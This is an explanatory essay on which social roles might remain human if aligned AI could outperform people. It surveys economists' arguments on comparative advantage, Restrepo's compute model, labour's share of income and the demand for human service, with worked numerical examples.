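# Which Social Roles Aligned AI Would Take Over and Which Would Be Kept for Humans

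## What it means for a role to stay human

A social role is a position with duties and standing that other people recognise, such as nurse, judge, shop assistant or government minister. People fill nearly all these positions today, largely because nothing else could do the work. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask which roles people would still hold if artificial intelligence (AI) could do almost every job better and more cheaply, and did it as the people it served intended. The answer depends on whether a role exists only to get something done, or whether it matters to somebody, perhaps a customer or a voter, that a person does it.

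A role can stay human even when AI does most of its tasks. A family doctor takes histories, reads test results, makes diagnoses and writes prescriptions. Software could take over each of these tasks while she remained the person patients go to see, and the one who signs the prescription and answers to a court or licensing body if it harms someone. If a clinic let an AI system make every diagnosis but she still met patients and signed for their treatment, the role would still be human. It would end if her patients stopped coming, even if she could still do everything she was trained to do.

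Forecasts of AI's effect on work usually start from tasks, because researchers can list them. Many use O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by what people in them do. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, objects that nobody can write a usefully complete description of a job, even in principle. He also points out that automation elsewhere may cause a job to grow or shrink. For example, anyone scoring occupations for "smartphone exposure" in 2005 would hardly have included taxi drivers. These are good reasons to distrust exact percentages of jobs at risk, but they offer little comfort, because the part of a job that the list leaves out may be one that nobody would pay for on its own.

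The question also assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it serves intend. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee this, so the assumption describes no existing system, but it does rule out some reasons for keeping a role human. A patient today might reasonably refuse an AI doctor because it invents facts, or because she suspects that it serves the company that sells it. Neither reason would apply to an accurate and faithful system, and there would be no need to employ a person merely to catch its mistakes. Other reasons could still apply. The patient may simply want a person, or think it wrong for a machine to tell parents that their child is dying. A statute may allow only a licensed human to prescribe, a labour contract may protect the post, or citizens may not want to hand over a position that carries power.

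By November 2026, AI had come some way towards the capability half of the assumption, as measured by its performance on tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with 65 points. It also reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time at sorting parts on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.2, which are 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with tools allowed. On AutomationBench, it scored 51.4%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

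### Three limits to automation

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits to automation but doubts the strength of each.

Susskind names the general equilibrium limit after the state an economy reaches once wages and prices have adjusted. Leaving people idle is a waste, so an economy gains by giving them the work with the lowest opportunity cost for them, even if machines would do it better. Cost matters as well as skill. Robots can already fold laundry more productively than cleaners, but cleaners still fold it because they are cheaper. He cautions that the argument shows some work would remain for people, but not that they could live on the wages.

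Preference limits arise where buyers care how a thing came about as well as what it is. Susskind's best example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and machines have since left every human player far behind, yet by the end of 2022 human chess was more popular than it had been in half a century. Susskind makes a similar point about empathy. A machine may work out what a dying patient feels, perhaps more accurately than a nurse would, but if the patient wants somebody to feel it with her, a machine without consciousness cannot do that. He worries that tastes can change. Few people prefer human service so strongly that no improvement in the result could outweigh that preference, and some may come to prefer the machine's work because a machine made it.

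Moral limits apply where people believe a human ought to do a task, regardless of their own preferences. People often demand a human in the loop, someone who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect, as when a judge passes sentence. Susskind tests such arguments by asking whether they depend on results at any point. Those that do will eventually fail, once machines are good enough. The belief that the process itself must be human can survive any improvement in machines, though he expects it to become harder to hold as the gap in results widens.

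Preference and moral limits apply to particular roles, as when an audience wants a human pianist or a defendant should face a human judge. But the general equilibrium limit protects human employment overall, not any particular role.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose a town has one doctor and rents one AI system with a robot body. In an hour, the machine can make 100 diagnoses or 4 home visits, and the doctor can make 2 diagnoses or 1 home visit. The machine is fifty times as fast at diagnosis and four times as fast at home visits. But it gives up 25 diagnoses for each home visit, while the doctor gives up only 2, so she has the comparative advantage in home visits.

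Suppose the machine and the doctor can each work ten hours, and the town needs 20 visits. If the doctor stays at home, the machine spends five hours on the visits and five on diagnosis, and the town gets 500 diagnoses. If the doctor makes ten of the visits, the machine finishes the other ten in two and a half hours and makes 750 diagnoses in the remaining time. Her work adds 250 diagnoses, even though the machine could have made each visit faster. If she had spent the day on diagnosis instead, she would have added 20.

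Each visit the doctor makes frees a quarter of an hour of machine time, so the town will pay her no more than that time costs. If the machine rents for 400 dollars an hour, she can earn up to 100 dollars an hour. If the machine's rent falls to 4 dollars, she can earn at most one dollar an hour, while her housing and groceries may cost as much as before.

Suppose next year's robot makes 200 visits an hour and still makes 100 diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it gives up two visits and the doctor gives up half a visit, so her comparative advantage has moved to diagnosis and she should stop visiting patients. An hour of her diagnoses frees a fiftieth of an hour of machine time, worth 8 dollars at the original rent of 400. The doctor has not changed, and neither has what her patients want from her. The principle of comparative advantage held throughout, but the robot's improvement moved her from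 visits to diagnosis and cut her maximum wage by more than nine tenths.

Economists who have modelled this disagree about where wages end up. In some of Susskind's models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. More hopeful models require the economy to keep creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage, which no economic law guarantees.

### Restrepo's model: better uses for computing power

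The example depends largely on the price of an hour of machine time. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) builds a model around that price in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work. For each kind of work, $\alpha$ is the number of units of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Under AGI every $\alpha$ is finite, so machines could in principle do everything, but it may not make sense to use them for everything, since compute is limited at any moment and has other uses. Restrepo also assumes that the stock of compute grows without bound.

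He then sorts work by what growth requires. Work is a "bottleneck" if output cannot keep growing forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, science, logistics, decision making and policing. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

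The main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and may permanently leave some supplementary work to people. The proof contradicts a common reading of comparative advantage, in which humans and machines each specialise. If machines did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, new data centres would increase output only in the machine half, and growth would stall. So machines must take on work in the human half as well. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, never required both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

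Restrepo therefore suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated". Compute would go to fusion energy or asteroid defence, while people would keep working in hotels, live performance and entertainment because replacing them would take more compute than it was worth. Lichtenberg (2026) stated the claim more strongly in Fortune, writing in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* that most human work would escape automation. Restrepo calls his version an "intriguing possibility" and proves only that some supplementary work may remain. His model does not determine how many people would do such work.

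The sorting also gives odd results as a guide to roles. A judge might keep her post because the economy can grow without more judging, while machines take over policing because the economy cannot grow without more of it. Neither outcome depends on whether humans should judge or police citizens. Restrepo says his examples are only illustrations and that the boundary will depend on what people in the future want.

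Restrepo's treatment of the human touch is more contestable. He grants that a therapist's empathy may be hard to copy, but handles this by raising $\alpha$, so that enough compute makes up for whatever the machine lacks. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless system could match the best therapists in the world and knew the patient perfectly, and whether parents would keep a sick child from superhuman medical care because it lacked the human touch. The medical example is persuasive, since parents want a cure, but the argument is weaker where the person is part of what the buyer is paying for. *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), gives the example of athletes. Spectators come for human struggle and achievement, and it is hard to see what amount of compute would be equivalent. The three economists think this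 matters little for the theory of growth, because an economy can grow without automating sport. It matters much more for the question of which roles stay human, because Restrepo assumes from the start that no role is human by its nature.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that full automation would come quickly even where it was technically possible. They cite a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This suggests that the family doctor would keep her job for longer, but it gives no reason to keep a human in the role once automation becomes cheaper.

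### A rising wage and a falling share

In Restrepo's model the wage of a worker whose skill $s$ machines can also supply settles at

$$W(s) = A \cdot \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

where $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute yields and $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$, the worker's compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace her in the most demanding thing she can do. This is the quarter-hour of machine time from the doctor's home visit in general form. Workers whose best use is supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this amount. If their wage rose to the ceiling, automating them would begin to pay. Their jobs survive because there are already enough people to do them cheaply, which is a rather bleak form of security.

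$A$ does not drift towards zero, unlike the rent in the town. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output, and in the long run each added unit of compute adds the same amount of output. Wages therefore settle at a positive level. Thompson and colleagues call constant returns a strong assumption. Scarce minerals might limit growth however much compute there is, and consumers change what they buy as they grow richer and can have enough of a particular good. If each extra unit of compute added less output than the last, the ceiling on the wages of replaceable workers would fall.

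Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages end up higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved into a zone without AI and produced as people did before. Their output would be worth their old wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument applies to total wages, not to each worker's, and Restrepo concedes that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other finite resources. Thompson and colleagues add that he starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear that workers would gain from automating the rest. Wages might also stop tracking what workers contribute if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

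None of this stops the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work rather than to owners of capital, from collapsing. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays its workers 60, and some decades later produces 10,000 and pays the same number of workers 120. Their wages have doubled, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. In Restrepo's model the share approaches zero, because human work is worth a fixed amount of compute while total compute keeps growing. He cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain and a possible $10^{54}$ for all computers in the distant future. Ten billion brains at the upper figure come to $10^{28}$, a tiny fraction of that. (Lichtenberg gives $10^{18}$ as the figure for all human brains together, but in the paper it is the top estimate for one.) By the same estimates, today's computers total about $10^{21}$,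 far less than the brains of the people now alive, so the limit is a long way off.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses Italians to illustrate the difference between wages and labour's share of income. Italians earn far less in total than the rest of the world, but their wages are higher than they would be if Italians were the only people on Earth. On the simplest model, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because people keep some comparative advantage and gain from trade, although the essay allows that wages might instead fall to zero. Labour's share of income probably shrinks towards zero in either case. Human-intrinsic goods, which buyers want only if a person provides them, would probably slow that decline but not reverse it.

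Even with good wages, a tiny labour share of income would change what it is like to hold a role. Forethought worries that influence over the future would concentrate among those who own or inherit capital. Restrepo suggests sharing the returns through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, but he thinks money would not restore everything. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he models it would hardly be affected. Many people get part of their standing from knowing that others would miss them. A doctor could keep her surgery and her patients, and earn more than before, but know that the town's health no longer depended on her.

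How wages change during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, machines take over a worker's tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limit is capability, and capability improves in jumps, a worker may earn a high premium for the last task that machines cannot do, then lose the whole premium at once when machines become able to do it.

### Candidate roles

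General models do not name specific roles, but an informal taxonomy posted in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, lists six groups of jobs that would resist automation even if AI outperformed people in all cognitive and physical work and had spread through a rich economy such as that of the United States. The taxonomy's percentages are guesses made as part of a thought exercise.

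| Group | Examples | What keeps people in the job | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent communicators | Software developers, project managers, marketing strategists | They find out what clients want and pass it on to AI systems | 40–80% fewer people for an equivalent system |
| Interpersonal specialists | Therapists and tutors online; nannies, primary school teachers and hospice carers in person | Clients value human presence | AI handles perhaps 80–90% of therapy requests; work done in person holds out much longer |
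| Decision arbiters | Judges, legislators, executives, military commanders | People will not give AI the final decision | Resistance thaws slowly; some posts stay human permanently |
| Authentic creatives | Memoirists, actors, painters, some singers | Audiences value work that comes out of a human life | AI makes 95–99% of content; human work keeps an outsized share of attention and revenue |
| Low-volume artisans | Violin makers, custom tailors, restorers | The market is too small to repay a specialised robot | Varies by trade |
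| Manual dexterity specialists | Plumbers, firefighters, dentists, janitors | Robots cost more than people | Automation speeds up once robots become cheaper |

The six groups would stay human for very different reasons. Artisans and manual workers are protected mostly by the cost of robots, and they would lose that protection if machines did the job more cheaply. The taxonomy attributes resistance to AI judges and commanders partly to distrust of AI, which aligned systems with a long record would reduce, leaving whatever moral objection people still had. Interpersonal specialists and creatives depend on Susskind's preference limit. A separate online post, *What other lines of work are safe from AI automation*, makes a similar case for doctors, lawyers, priests, nurses and babysitters, suggesting that people might pay at least ten times as much for a human who does the work less well, perhaps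 because they trust humans more. The post also expresses doubt that this preference would outlast a very large difference in price. Many people sincerely say they would never let a machine treat their family, but few of them have yet had to pay more for a human.

Intent communicators do not fit comfortably within any of Susskind's limits. The taxonomy's example is a programmer who no longer writes code. She meets with the chief executive, interviews customers, picks up what people say away from their screens, and turns all of it into precise instructions for the AI system that builds the software. This requires a deep understanding of the software, but customers do not particularly want a human go-between, and nobody thinks it wrong to do without one. She is useful as long as the AI cannot find out for itself what people want, and an AI that reliably does what people intend has to be fairly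 good at finding that out. The taxonomy predicts that such jobs will go mostly to a few senior people, with few openings for beginners, although cheaper systems may mean many more systems to run. It predicts that even these posts will erode over time, as clients get used to dealing with the AI directly and more of the important conversations move online.

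## Whether richer buyers will keep paying for human service

A preference for human service protects a role only while enough buyers pay for it. Therapists and nannies could lose their work without anyone deciding to give it to machines, if a few more clients each year chose the cheaper option or spent their money on something else. Several economists expect the opposite, because they think AI will make most goods so cheap that people will have more money left to spend on the company and attention of other people.

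### Jobs that outlived their machines

*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, by the economist Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, starts with jobs that machines could have taken long ago. The player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895, played from a roll of punched paper while a person pumped the pedals. Hardly anyone uses one now, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. Recorded music was a more serious threat. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised sound to the cinema in 1927, musicians paid for a campaign against "canned music", and cinemas did stop hiring them. Yet more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, the highest number since at least 1850. Bars pay even bad bands to play, although their customers could hear the best recordings ever made almost for free.

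A reader commenting on Ozimek's EIG essay calculated the change in musicians per head, which the essay had left out. The US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 but the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are about half as many per head. Live music survived as the country became many times richer, but most of the extra money went to other things.

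Ozimek's other main example is the waiter. In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's put tablets on the tables of 125 branches so customers could order and pay without help. Thousands of restaurants now have them, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs rather than people, puts the figure at 2.3 million and expects it to fall by only 1% in a decade. Ozimek overstates the case when he writes that the job has been fully automated "on paper", because a tablet cannot carry a plate or wipe a table. Many waiters may have kept their jobs because restaurants had no robot for the rest of the work. His better evidence is how restaurants use the staff they keep. At Olive Garden, a chain with tablets on its tables, a waiter still greets customers and offers to take the order. Expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more people, and Ozimek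 once visited one that employed two men to open the front door and greet guests by name.

Ozimek concludes that the human touch is probably a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, though he admits that evidence is hard to find. Readers of the EIG essay then argued about whether live music qualifies. One thought it could not if a richer public hired fewer musicians per head. Another replied that rich people bought more horses than poor people in 1880 and still do, yet there are far fewer horses today because things other than income changed. The first reader said this made Ozimek's argument weaker, since AI might do to human workers what those changes did to horses.

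The second reader was right about the definition, and the first was right about what follows from it. A good can be normal every year, meaning that people with more money buy more of it, and still almost disappear. We can't infer what a richer society with better machines will buy from the fact that people with more money buy more human service today. Much of the dispute among economists is about how well today's pattern predicts that future demand.

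### From cheap goods to the relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how AI could increase spending on human service by making people richer. AI lowers the cost of commodities, meaning goods whose value does not depend on who made them, so prices fall and the same income buys more. People soon have enough of many commodities and spend the gain on things with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them grows faster than income. Imas thinks these will often belong to what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing the service is part of its value. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, guides and craftspeople, as well as much of hospitality.

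Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 80 on commodities and 20 on human service. Machines then cut the price of commodities by three quarters. The household can now buy everything it bought before for 40, which leaves it 60. If it divides the 60 equally between commodities and human service, it spends 50 on each. It buys two and a half times as many commodities as before, but human service has risen from a fifth of its budget to half.

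Changes in relative prices strengthen the effect. If machines make cars more cheaply each year but a nurse still looks after the same number of patients, nursing becomes more expensive relative to cars and takes a larger share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually consider it a problem, because it makes schools and hospitals hard to pay for. Imas welcomes it because it would keep people employed.

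He points to farming as a precedent. About 40% of US workers were on farms in 1900 and less than 2% are now, though Americans eat more. His modern example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake. The company now hires more baristas per shop, and its chief executive says handwritten notes on cups are among the things that persuade customers to stay. One firm's change of plan is weak evidence, but coffee is a useful case because machines have been able to make it for years.

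Imas bases the claim that income drives such shifts on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, *Econometrica*, 2021). The three economists asked why employment moves from farms to factories and then to services. One possible reason is a price effect: some sectors' products become cheaper relative to others, and people adjust what they buy. The other is an income effect: as people grow richer, they buy a different mix even if relative prices stay the same. Using data from 39 countries since the Second World War, Comin and colleagues found that income effects account for over 73% of the movement of jobs within countries that their model predicts. (Imas gives the figure as over 75%.) They estimate that when an average US household's total spending rises by 10%, its spending rises by 12% on services, 8.3% on manufactured goods and 3.7% on food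 and other farm products.

The 73% estimate is less certain than it seems. An earlier study of the United States by the economist Timo Boppart found that price and income effects mattered about equally, and Comin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the two studies' assumptions about how buyers respond to prices. A bigger problem for Imas is that their "services" category is much broader than his relational sector and includes both bank websites and hospice nurses. Rising incomes also shift spending towards services less strongly as countries get richer. In 2000, a 10% rise in total spending would have raised spending on services by 12.9% in Tanzania but only 10.4% in the Netherlands, where services already made up most of the budget, so spending on them could not grow much faster than the total. Comin and colleagues' paper gives good reason to expect that richer people will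 keep changing what they buy, but little indication of whether they will choose human or automated services.

Imas's evidence from household surveys is closer to the sector he describes. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, which uses consumer spending data to show that richer households devote a larger share of their budgets to labour-intensive goods and services. Labour-intensive goods and services are those whose cost is largely wages, whether or not the buyer cares who did the work. For example, a restaurant's wage bill includes the dishwasher's pay as well as the waiter's, but a diner who enjoys talking to the waiter may never think about who washes the plates.

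Hubmer also found that labour's share of US income fell as the country grew richer, even though the change in spending favoured labour. According to Forethought's summary of his result, people kept finding new uses for capital, and in recent decades these outweighed all opposing effects. Imas accepts this and says he is not predicting a rise in labour's share of national income.

### What buyers pay for a human maker

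Imas argues that spending on human work should keep growing even as people tire of other things, because people want what others want and cannot have. He takes this idea from the French theorist René Girard, who called it mimetic desire. Someone who has all the shirts they need may still want to be ahead of the neighbours, and more shirts will not satisfy that wish.

Imas and Madarasz built a theory of exchange on this motive in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They also tested it in an experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*, in which 95 participants in two groups bid for the same T-shirt. Everyone in the first group could bid, but the researchers excluded some people in the second at random before bidding began. The median bid among the rest of the second group was $5, twice that of the first.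 The bidders were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anybody.

Later, Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied what they told bidders about AI's part in making each one. Imas reports that being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-made work. He thinks buyers see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies there are.

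These percentages measure what scarcity adds, not what people will pay for a human artist. If human and AI prints both sold for $10 as one of many copies, an only copy would sell for $14.40 if a person had made it and $12.10 if AI had. But if the AI print were more attractive and started at $13, its only copy would sell for $15.73, more than the human one. The T-shirt result is also doubtful evidence of demand for human service, because the researchers made the shirts more desirable simply by turning people away, and a company could do the same with a machine-made product.

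Exclusivity is also an odd explanation for much of the relational sector. A patient who wants a human nurse does not want her more because patients in the next ward don't have one. When Imas extends his argument to nurses and teachers, he talks about their warmth, memory and judgment. These are better reasons for wanting a person, but they don't make demand insatiable, as exclusivity was supposed to, because a patient can have enough nursing.

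Plenty of evidence shows that people at least say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers showed people the same work under different labels. Participants who believed that AI had made a painting liked it less and rated it less beautiful, less profound and worth less. In one study they did so even though they said they could not tell the human and AI works apart. Other studies found similar effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines. People seem to value the effort behind a work and its connection to someone's mind and experience.

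People who rate AI work lower may still be willing to pay as much for it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared what 654 participants thought of a piece of writing with what they would pay for it. Willingness to pay did not differ between the AI and human labels, even among people who said they valued human writing. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI designed games and consumers said what they would pay for them. Consumers preferred the AI's games even when the researchers made it very clear that no human had taken part. Consumers also knew how much effort the human designers had put in, which usually makes buyers value a product more, but the researchers found no sign that they valued a game more because a human had made it.

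These results count against a general human premium, though perhaps not against Imas's list of jobs. Someone playing a game never meets its designer, so experiments on AI empathy and service are closer to the relationship between a client and the therapist she may see for an hour a week. Still, these results suggest that surveys overstate how much people will pay for human work when they don't see who did it.

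### How a mild preference could take over the budget

Even a weak preference for human service could absorb most spending if machine-made goods became plentiful enough. The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's essay, illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a typical person is:

$$u(K,L) = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Here $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human service. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of satisfaction in total, and human service at most 1. So the person could live almost as well without any human service and never wants it desperately.

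What she will pay for a little more of something depends on how much more satisfaction it brings. Economists call this its marginal utility. If a machine-made good and an hour of human service cost the same but the service added more, she would buy more service and fewer goods until the difference disappeared. Prices therefore end up proportional to marginal utility, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human service. Multiplying each price by the quantity sold gives total spending on each. If all spending on human service goes to workers and all other spending to the owners of machines, the labour share is

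$$\frac{L e^{-L}}{L e^{-L} + 10K e^{-K}}$$

The number of people does not grow with the number of machines, so $L$ can stay at 1 while $K$ rises.

| Machine-made goods per person ($K$) | Marginal utility of machine-made goods | Marginal utility of human service | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but their price relative to human service falls by more than 99%. People own more machine-made goods than ever, but spend nearly all their money on concerts, sport and whatever else they want a human to provide.

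Labour's share of income falls from 29% at $K = 0.1$ to 9% at $K = 1$ before it starts to rise. If the formula were right, people living through early automation would see that share shrinking and might reasonably assume it would keep shrinking.

Trammell thinks standard economic models miss this possibility because of their simplifying assumptions. They usually assume that an economy produces a single good, which people can either consume or turn into new machines. In such a model, labour can keep its share only if nobody can build machines without it, which is hard to believe once robots can do everything a human body can. But human service could remain scarce among the things people consume, even if robots built all the robots. Most models also assume that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

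### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

Trammell makes the case for a high labour share but argues that it probably won't happen. The formula includes only one scarce thing, while the real economy would have many. Beaches, minerals and cleared flight paths for private jets do not multiply when robots do. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US national output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%, so future spending is at least as likely to go to land and minerals as to musicians.

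Other goods stay valuable because people use them to compete with each other. If two companies both double their advertising, neither gains on the other, but neither can stop without falling behind. Where the value of advertising depends on a company's share of the total, doubling everyone's advertising cuts its price by no more than half, so total spending on it does not fall. The effect could be stronger in war, because if the side that spends slightly more is almost certain to win, each side has reason to keep increasing its spending however large both armies already are. Some buyers may also always want more, such as Trammell's imagined philanthropist, who can turn capital into happy artificial minds and values the millionth as much as the first. Spending on any of these could take money that would go to human performers under the formula.

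Time with people may also become too costly, even if they charge nothing. Most human service today produces something people can use without giving up much else. In a future where the human touch is all that a worker adds, the buyer has to spend time on it, and she could spend that time on something better. Trammell changes the formula to show this:

$$u(K,L) = (1-L)\,N(1 - e^{-K}) + L$$

$L$ is now the fraction of her time that she spends with a human provider, and $N$ is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a person is worth 1, and an hour with the machines is worth $N(1 - e^{-K})$. With $K = 1$ and $N = 1$, the machine hour is worth 0.63, so she spends all her time with people. If $N$ rises to 2, the machine hour is worth 1.26 and she spends none. The price of human service does not appear in the formula, so she would still choose the machines if human service were free. Trammell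 compares this with films that he would pay not to watch, and with passengers who like driverless taxis so much that they would turn down a free ride with a human driver.

The formula makes her switch completely because it treats the tenth hour with a person as worth as much as the first. Most people would presumably want some human company before they turned to the machines, so a more realistic version would leave a few hours for it. The limit on time is also a serious threat to actors, whose audiences could be watching something else, but much less of a threat to surgeons, whose patients are asleep during the operation and couldn't use that time for anything else.

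Trammell puts most weight on the arrival of new goods. In the first formula, machine-made goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, because people eventually have enough of everything on sale. But inventors keep adding things to buy. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people can have enough of the horses, cheese and yurts their neighbours produce. Songs still need singers, so the economists predict that spending on songs will one day take over the economy. A thousand years later, close to 100% of spending still goes to other things, because people buy new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could have replaced.

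He captures this by replacing the fixed 10 with $N$, which now stands for the range of goods that people have invented:

$$u = N(1 - e^{-K/N}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

With $L = 1$, $K = 10$ and $N = 10$, the labour share is 9%. If machine-made goods increase tenfold but nobody invents anything new, so that $N$ stays at 10, the labour share rises to 99%. If $N$ also rises tenfold, the labour share falls to 1%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether new goods keep pace with the quantity of capital. Trammell expects them to, since intelligent machines would be able to do the inventing.

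Trammell thinks being human would protect workers only about as well as a famous name protects an old drink, though he grants that it might do better in sport and chess. He cites Coca-Cola, whose original drink had more than 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% now, although its maker controls the supply and many people love it. Rival companies kept inventing different drinks rather than selling ever more of one alternative.

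The comparison with Coca-Cola is fair for entertainment, where one pleasure easily replaces another. It is weaker for someone who wants a priest to hear her confession or a family friend to look after her children, because a new kind of film can't replace either. But she might still spend a smaller share of her income on such services because there would be so much else to buy, and Trammell's argument depends only on that share falling.

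Status-seeking could also shift spending away from human services. Imas expects rich people to compete for status by buying scarce human work. Trammell agrees that they will at first, but notes that they can also compete by owning impressive businesses, which he suspects is part of why Elon Musk bought Twitter and Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin. At the extreme, they compete directly over who is richest. People who invest their money will end up richer than those who spend it on servants and handmade clothes, so investors' tastes will count for more in the economy over time. In principle, two people competing to own the most machines could push labour's share of income towards zero.

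### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

In his essay, Imas wrote that Trammell was asking what happens to labour's share of income in the very long run, as capital and new products multiply, whereas he himself was asking which sectors would gain spending and jobs in rich countries as commodities became cheap. A sector's share of spending can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose that the relational sector takes 30 of every 100 dollars that people spend and pays 20 of them in wages, while the rest of the economy pays 40 in wages, so labour's share is 60%. Later the relational sector takes 60 dollars, but its clinics and schools have automated everything except the time that staff spend with patients and pupils, so the sector pays only 9 in wages. The rest of the economy pays none. The sector's share of spending has doubled, while labour's share of income has fallen from 60%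 to 9%.

Trammell replied in the comments below the essay that, if that was the difference, his own analysis was the one relevant to the future labour share. He also objected to Imas using what today's billionaires spend on handmade clothes, art and carefully prepared food to learn about the future. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society is now hundreds of times richer, but performers still receive almost none of its spending. One could not predict how an American on $40,000 a year would spend it by studying someone in medieval England who had forty times the average income.

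Imas replied that performers were the wrong test because he had in mind education, care, hospitality, therapy and good local service, which by his count already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He expected machines to take over many of the tasks in these jobs, leaving the human part as the main thing customers pay for. He also rejected the medieval comparison because a medieval lord could not choose between a handmade shirt and a cheap machine-made one. Rich people today can, and many still choose the handmade shirt. He had similarly argued that the decline of craftsmen after industrialisation shows only what people do while money is tight, and that they may start paying for human work again once everyone can afford the machine-made version.

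When Trammell pressed Imas on whether they were really asking different questions, Imas conceded that his sentence "does overstate" the difference and that the questions overlap. Both accept that new products will keep arriving, but they disagree about whether these will outweigh the shift in spending towards human service. Imas thinks labour's share may fall but will remain substantial, while Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero. Trammell also conceded that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal over time and could keep rising.

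Imas makes the stronger argument about performers, since few of the people whose jobs are at stake sing or act for a living. But his figure of 50 million counts jobs in whole sectors, presumably including many people whom customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks. Nobody has yet measured how much of a nurse's or teacher's pay is for being human and how much is for work that no machine can do yet. Without that measurement, the growth of health care and education cannot show that people want human service more as they get richer, because until recently they had no other kind to buy.

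Trammell's objection about billionaires seems to deserve more weight than Imas gave it. Rich people today can choose only from existing products, so we cannot tell from their choices what they would do with products that do not exist yet.

### Who could afford a person

Both essays mostly describe a typical buyer, but incomes may be very unequal. Trammell's first formula already makes human service a luxury. Suppose there are 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human service per person, and almost everybody has the average income. At the resulting prices, somebody with less than 38% of the average income buys no human service, because machine-made goods give her more for her money. Somebody extremely rich spends about five sixths of her budget on human service. One reader of the EIG essay expected health care to divide similarly, with robot nurses for the poor and human nurses for people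 who could pay.

Workers might be too poor to buy one another's services. Several readers of Imas's essay objected that most people live on their wages, so if AI took their jobs, they could not pay for each other's therapy or restaurant meals and would have to sell their services to the few who owned the machines. One reader doubted that so small a group could employ everybody else, since even the rich have limited time, and thought the result would look more feudal than prosperous, with many workers competing to serve a few households. If 1,000 families owned all the machines in a country with a million workers, each family would have to employ 1,000 people, and it is hard to see what work most of them would do.

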